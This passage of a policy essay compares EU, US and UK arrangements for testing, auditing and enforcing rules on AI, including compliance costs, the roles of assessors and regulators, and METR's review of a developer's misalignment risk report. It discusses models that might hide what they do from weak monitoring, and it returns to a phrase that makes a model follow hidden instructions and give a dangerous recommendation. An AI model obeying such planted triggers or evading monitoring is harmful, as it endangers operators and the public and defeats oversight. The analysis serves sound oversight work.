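- AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on dedicated staff, plus 10–20% of their managers' time.
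- One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000–300,000 a year.

DIGITALEUROPE doesn't show its calculation. The three amounts add up to €600,000 using the top of the range for legal technology, but they come from different companies in different fields, and the annual totals may already include staff. A company that spent €100,000 on staff and €200,000 on certification would spend €300,000 in its first year. Even if all of that were duplication, the saving would be half what DIGITALEUROPE claimed.

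The estimated costs of the AI Act are also unlikely to be all duplication, and only the work that repeats what product law already requires would disappear. The robot maker will still have to test its camera, keep logs and report serious incidents once the new machinery requirements apply. The study's 23 interviews can't establish what is typical. Two of its three authors work for CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and one of them is on the board of the German AI Association.

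Compliance is still a burden, and it is heaviest for small companies because most of the cost doesn't depend on sales. If compliance costs €300,000, it adds €60 to the price of each device for a company that sells 5,000, and €6,000 for one that sells 50. Uncertainty adds to the cost. One manufacturer told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it had developed its AI but didn't know which validation methods an assessor would accept. Some established health care and legal technology companies, however, thought regulation might increase trust in their products.

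The 2026 amendment eases requirements for small companies without removing tests. They can use a simplified form for their technical documents, which assessors must accept, and follow a simpler version of some quality management rules. This is better than dropping a safety requirement, because a faulty device is just as dangerous to a patient when a small company makes it.

### When the rules start, and what happens if they are late

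| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on merging AI checks with product procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts on equivalence |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Section A products (originally August 2027), and the new AI requirements for machinery |

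Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Companies probably could not have complied properly with requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. But the delay leaves some AI-specific risks without a binding test for another year or more. Sector law still applies, so a medical device has to pass its usual assessment, but that assessment may not cover bias or hidden instructions.

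The delay can have effects well beyond 2028 because types of system already on the market are exempt. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a device on 1 August 2028 could keep the whole model exempt for years.

The timetable is also tight for companies. Kilian and colleagues found that companies need at least 12 months to implement standards. If the Commission adopts an equivalence act on the last permitted day, Parliament and the Council can object until November 2027, or until February 2028 if one of them extends the period. A device maker would then have only six to nine months between knowing for certain which duties apply and having to meet them. The triage company could have even less time, because its product is also a listed use and the December 2027 date seems to apply to it.

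If the Commission misses its deadlines, medical device makers will have to follow both laws in full, which costs money but keeps patients protected. But the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so if the additions to the Machinery Regulation aren't ready by August 2028, the robot maker will have to meet only the existing machinery rules.

Lawmakers could have prevented this by keeping machinery in Section A until the new requirements took effect. If they decide to move medical devices as well, they should write that condition into the law. The Commission could reduce the effect of a delay on device makers by publishing its equivalence decisions one duty at a time, starting with the easiest, instead of waiting until it has settled them all.

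## Who tests, who decides and with what powers

Whichever law covers the hospital's triage assistant, applying it involves four tasks. Someone has to write the test, by choosing the cases and setting the limit on missed emergencies, and someone has to run it. Someone has to judge the result, for example by deciding whether an assistant that shortens every queue is acceptable if it slightly exceeds the limit. Someone also has to enforce that decision, if necessary by ordering the hospital to switch the assistant off.

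A company that chooses and runs the safety tests for its own product could pick a test that the product happens to pass. Suppose there are five respectable ways to test whether an AI assistant misses emergencies, and an unsafe assistant has a 20% chance of passing each. If the company runs all five and the results are independent, the assistant has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one, and the company could report only that result.

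### Four roles and four candidates

The organisations that could run tests or make decisions are the developer, a central AI body such as the EU's AI Office, a sector regulator such as a medical-device authority, and an independent assessor such as METR or a commercial testing firm. They differ in expertise, access to the model, independence from the company, and capacity (staff, computers and time).

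| | Developer | Central AI body | Sector regulator | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Knows the model best, may avoid its weak points | Good for hazards common to all fields | Knows what a serious error is in its field | May have seen several companies' models |
| Running it | Most access and capacity, least independence | Needs a right of access and scarce staff | Can inspect products, rarely the model | Sees what the contract or the law allows |
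| Judging the result | Has a financial interest in a pass | Can weigh dangers to the whole public | Can weigh harm against benefit in its field | Can advise, but doesn't answer to voters |
| Enforcing the decision | Can withdraw a model fastest, if it wants to | Can act against the model's developer | Can act against products in its field | Can only publish or refuse to sign |

Developers should probably run most of the tests, because nobody else can try a model thousands of times during training. An outsider can then rerun a random sample of the tests to check the results. If 5% of the developer's results were wrong, through carelessness or dishonesty, an outsider who reran 60 tests would find at least one wrong result about 95% of the time.

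A public authority should decide whether one missed emergency in 1,000 is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question. An assessor can tell the authority how confident the assessor is in the number.

Giving the roles to separate organisations takes time, since each extra organisation needs access, contracts and secure computers. The most important separation is between whoever wants the product to pass and whoever decides whether it does. The same organisation can often both write a test and run it.

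### The American review of frontier models

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a federal body to write AI rules, according to the National Governors Association's summary, *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It also recommended that Congress make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced models. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found the framework short on details.

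Cyberattacks don't belong to any one sector, though, and the government soon gave the job of testing for them to its security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a review of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

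1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
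4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. That is 21 or 22 working days, barely more than the 20 that the EU code suggests for testing alone. If the government found a serious problem in the fourth week, the developer would have almost no time to fix it and test again. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help with a pathogen wouldn't qualify.

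The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Three departments develop the benchmark together, but that doesn't resolve the objection, because the director still controls both the threshold and the verdict. If a model scored 62 against a secret threshold of 60, the director could raise the threshold to 65 and nobody outside would know.

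The federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, though federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they would be much less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the department that sponsors them. As assessors, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

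There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since developers could train a model on published ones and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for using the score. In a driving test, learners know what counts as a fail but not which route the examiner will take.

The government has also kept the framework for the voluntary review secret. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 documents it had found were exempt from release, including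 a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

### Is the review really voluntary?

Under the executive order, the review must not be interpreted as a licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

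This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a strong critic of the administration. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the review as de facto licensing. Just Security, a law journal, points out that a compulsory system would need to be based on a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one.

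Two cases in one month show that the government can keep a model from the public using a power outside the review, and that developers have to take this into account when officials make a "request". They don't prove that every developer now needs permission. Because the government can enforce its decisions without a public criterion, a company can't find out in advance what it has to fix, and one that officials dislike can't show that they held it to a stricter standard than its competitors.

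The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and court review. That seems right, and disclosure would also help an administration acting in good faith, since a published reason is easier to defend.

Illinois has taken a very different approach. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law Illinois passed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors are outside both the company and the government. The federal review is better timed because it happens before release, whereas a model released the day after an Illinois audit could be in use for a year before the next one.

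The two could complement each other, but the White House also recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress agreed, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### What only the EU's AI Office can do

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model normally tests it and judges the results first, and a public authority can then check that work. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers. A national authority that suspects a problem with a model can ask the Commission to act, but can't open its own case against the developer. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also restrict the model's access to the market or order the developer to reduce a risk.

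The main advantage of having only the AI Office evaluate models is that a developer deals with one examiner. If each of the 27 member states ran its own 20-day evaluation of the same model, the testing would total 540 working days, mostly to answer the same questions. The disadvantage is that nobody else can step in if the AI Office is slow or short of staff.

The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office a similar exclusive role for finished systems when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions: national authorities remain responsible for sensitive or already supervised fields, such as law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions, and the authorities for regulated products, such as medical devices, remain responsible for AI in those products.

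The exceptions make sense because a bank supervisor already knows the bank's customers, finances and past mistakes. But dividing responsibility by who made the model oddly gives identical products different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a companion chatbot for teenagers if the model's developer built it, while a national authority generally supervises an identical chatbot that another company built on the same model. The teenagers face the same risk, so the two authorities should at least use the same test.

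Under the EU code, developers also have to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they have to agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer that can't find anyone qualified after a reasonable search can go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

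These qualifications cover competence and secrecy in much more detail than independence. An evaluator could meet all of them and still get 80% of its income from one developer. A limit on that share, or a duty to publish it, would be simple to add.

### What Britain's tester can't do

Britain's AI Security Institute writes and runs tests, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety.

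The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Most of them fit the four roles:

| Role | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Writing the test | No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Running it | No legal power to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims |
| Judging the result | No safety evidence required before release |
| Enforcing the decision | No power to restrict or halt deployment, weak controls on training and on models in use inside companies, weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
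| Finding and repairing harm afterwards | No compulsory incident reports, weak liability and redress, too little protection for whistleblowers |

The committee thinks no single remedy is enough and suggests that five may be necessary: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

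The powers to get access and to stop a release seem the most urgent, because nobody outside the company can produce the evidence without access, and the company can ignore that evidence if no one can stop the release. Companies that now share information freely might respond by handing over only what the law demands. Britain could reduce this risk by keeping the institute as a tester and giving a different body the power to stop a release.

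British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could order a company to stop offering a model to British customers, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Even the institute's current access to models might depend on the US government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

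Before the report came out, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Byrne questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

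Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham picked up. Byrne is not a neutral judge of his own committee's influence, and Burnham was answering questions, not replying formally to the ten points. The institute will continue to rely on companies' goodwill until Parliament passes a law.

### Auditing the developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a larger role for independent auditors. These auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its models and practices with relevant standards. To do this, they would get deep, secure access to non-public information.

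The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, which would need methods that don't exist yet. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

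Stating an audit's level is useful because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to a year of access. The level doesn't determine who pays, though. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a harsh auditor may lose next year's contract. This can make an audit nearly worthless, even though the report looks the same.

Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have a serious hidden weakness, and an audit never reports one that isn't there. A good auditor finds 14 of the 20 and issues 86 clean reports, of which 6 are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has a 7% chance of a serious weakness. If pressure from clients means an auditor finds only 4, then 16 of its 96 clean reports are wrong, or 17%. That is only slightly below the 20% chance before any audit, so a clean report from this auditor provides little information. But customers, insurers and regulators might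 trust it as much as one from the good auditor.

It would be better for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors. The public body could also occasionally plant known faults and count how many each auditor catches. This is the only direct way to tell the two auditors in the example apart, and it would help reduce false assurance regardless of who paid the auditors.

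The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Suppose auditing one frontier developer takes five specialists three months. Auditing ten developers every year would then take 150 person-months of work, or about 13 full-time people. If 1,000 products in medicine, banking and schools each needed one specialist for a month every year, that would take another 83 full-time people. Very few people can examine the most advanced models, and the developers want to hire them too. But the sector layer would be short of more people, which is a reason to reuse baseline evidence and to have one assessor test a school product on behalf of all schools.

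Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an auditor may learn how to get round a filter or how a company protects its model from theft. The public report should still state what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, and where the two disagreed, because readers cannot tell a well-supported pass from a lenient one by the verdict alone.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much an outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, so a regulator that wanted only a yes or no would have learned almost nothing new from the review.

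METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. So if the next version is much better at acting on its own and hiding what it does, the reviewers have to redo their assessment, even if Anthropic has kept every safeguard in place.

METR could not confirm that the models were free of misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a more serious limit than an incomplete test, because if the methods could miss a higher risk, not finding one is weak evidence that it is absent.

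METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since they could help someone avoid detection, but an outsider had to see them to judge the company's claim about its monitoring.

The review is an encouraging sign that evaluators can be independent, because METR published criticism of the company that had given it access. But METR can't order Anthropic to improve its monitoring or delay a model. One review also can't show how a less willing company would behave, since a company with more to hide could decline to invite evaluators. A regime would need a right of access to deal with such companies, and a regulator that had to respond to the findings.

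### When one model fails in several sectors

The odd phrase that makes a model follow hidden instructions is a good test of any division of powers. The phrase led the model to produce a strange summary at the clinic and a dangerous recommendation at the power company. Only the model's developer could properly fix the problem, but someone has to connect the two incidents before anyone can tell the developer what is wrong.

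Pooling incident reports makes it much faster to detect a fault that affects several sectors. Suppose ten sector regulators each see 0.4 incidents a month from the same fault, and people suspect a pattern after three. A regulator working alone will need seven or eight months on average to reach three, while a central body that receives all the reports will need about three weeks.

For this to work, the reports have to be comparable and specific enough for others to use. A good report would name the model and its version, describe the product's instructions, filters and tools, and include the input that caused the failure, with personal details removed. Reports should also cover near misses, because an operator at the power company may have caught the mistake before it caused harm.

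The central body would then try to reproduce the failure in the model outside the product. If it can, every product built on that version may have the fault, and every sector regulator needs to know the same day. If it can't, the cause is probably in one product, and the case goes back to that product's regulator.

Existing arrangements cover parts of this:

- In the EU, an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. This suits a slow investigation of bias in credit scoring better than a fault that could black out a city.
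- In the United States, Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that checks reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates the repairs with AI companies and operators of infrastructure. It is a good model for sharing findings, but participation is voluntary, and a chatbot that regularly misses heart attacks isn't a software vulnerability in the usual sense.
- Britain has many regulators that deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body to coordinate them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

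Sector regulators also have to look actively for problems, because a central body can only combine reports that have been written. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British financial regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

Secret results make it harder to share findings in the other direction. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, an energy regulator needs to know before it lets the model's agent run a grid. A short instruction would be enough, without the classified questions or the score. For example, the NSA could tell the regulator not to give this version direct access to control systems until the developer has fixed a certain weakness.

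The regulators may also disagree about what to do. Taking the model offline for everyone would protect the power grid, but it would switch off the clinic's summariser, and doctors who rely on it would have to read every record themselves. Blocking the odd phrase in incoming letters for a week might be enough at the clinic. The central body knows how far the fault has spread, but the sector regulators are better placed to judge the harm a shutdown would do.

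It seems best to let each sector regulator suspend a use in its own field at once, without asking anyone. The central body would have the power to make the developer fix the fault, and to suspend the model everywhere if the danger is severe and urgent. It should consult the sector regulators first if there is time, and its suspension should end after a few weeks unless it publishes its reasons and a court can review them. If a product has no sector regulator, as with the shop's chatbot, the central body would have to take on that role too.

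Contracts can discourage organisations from reporting faults in the AI they use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to these organisations. If a contract makes the clinic pay for harm from a fault that only the developer can repair, the clinic has a good reason not to report the fault. The same fault may then affect the power company that uses the same system.
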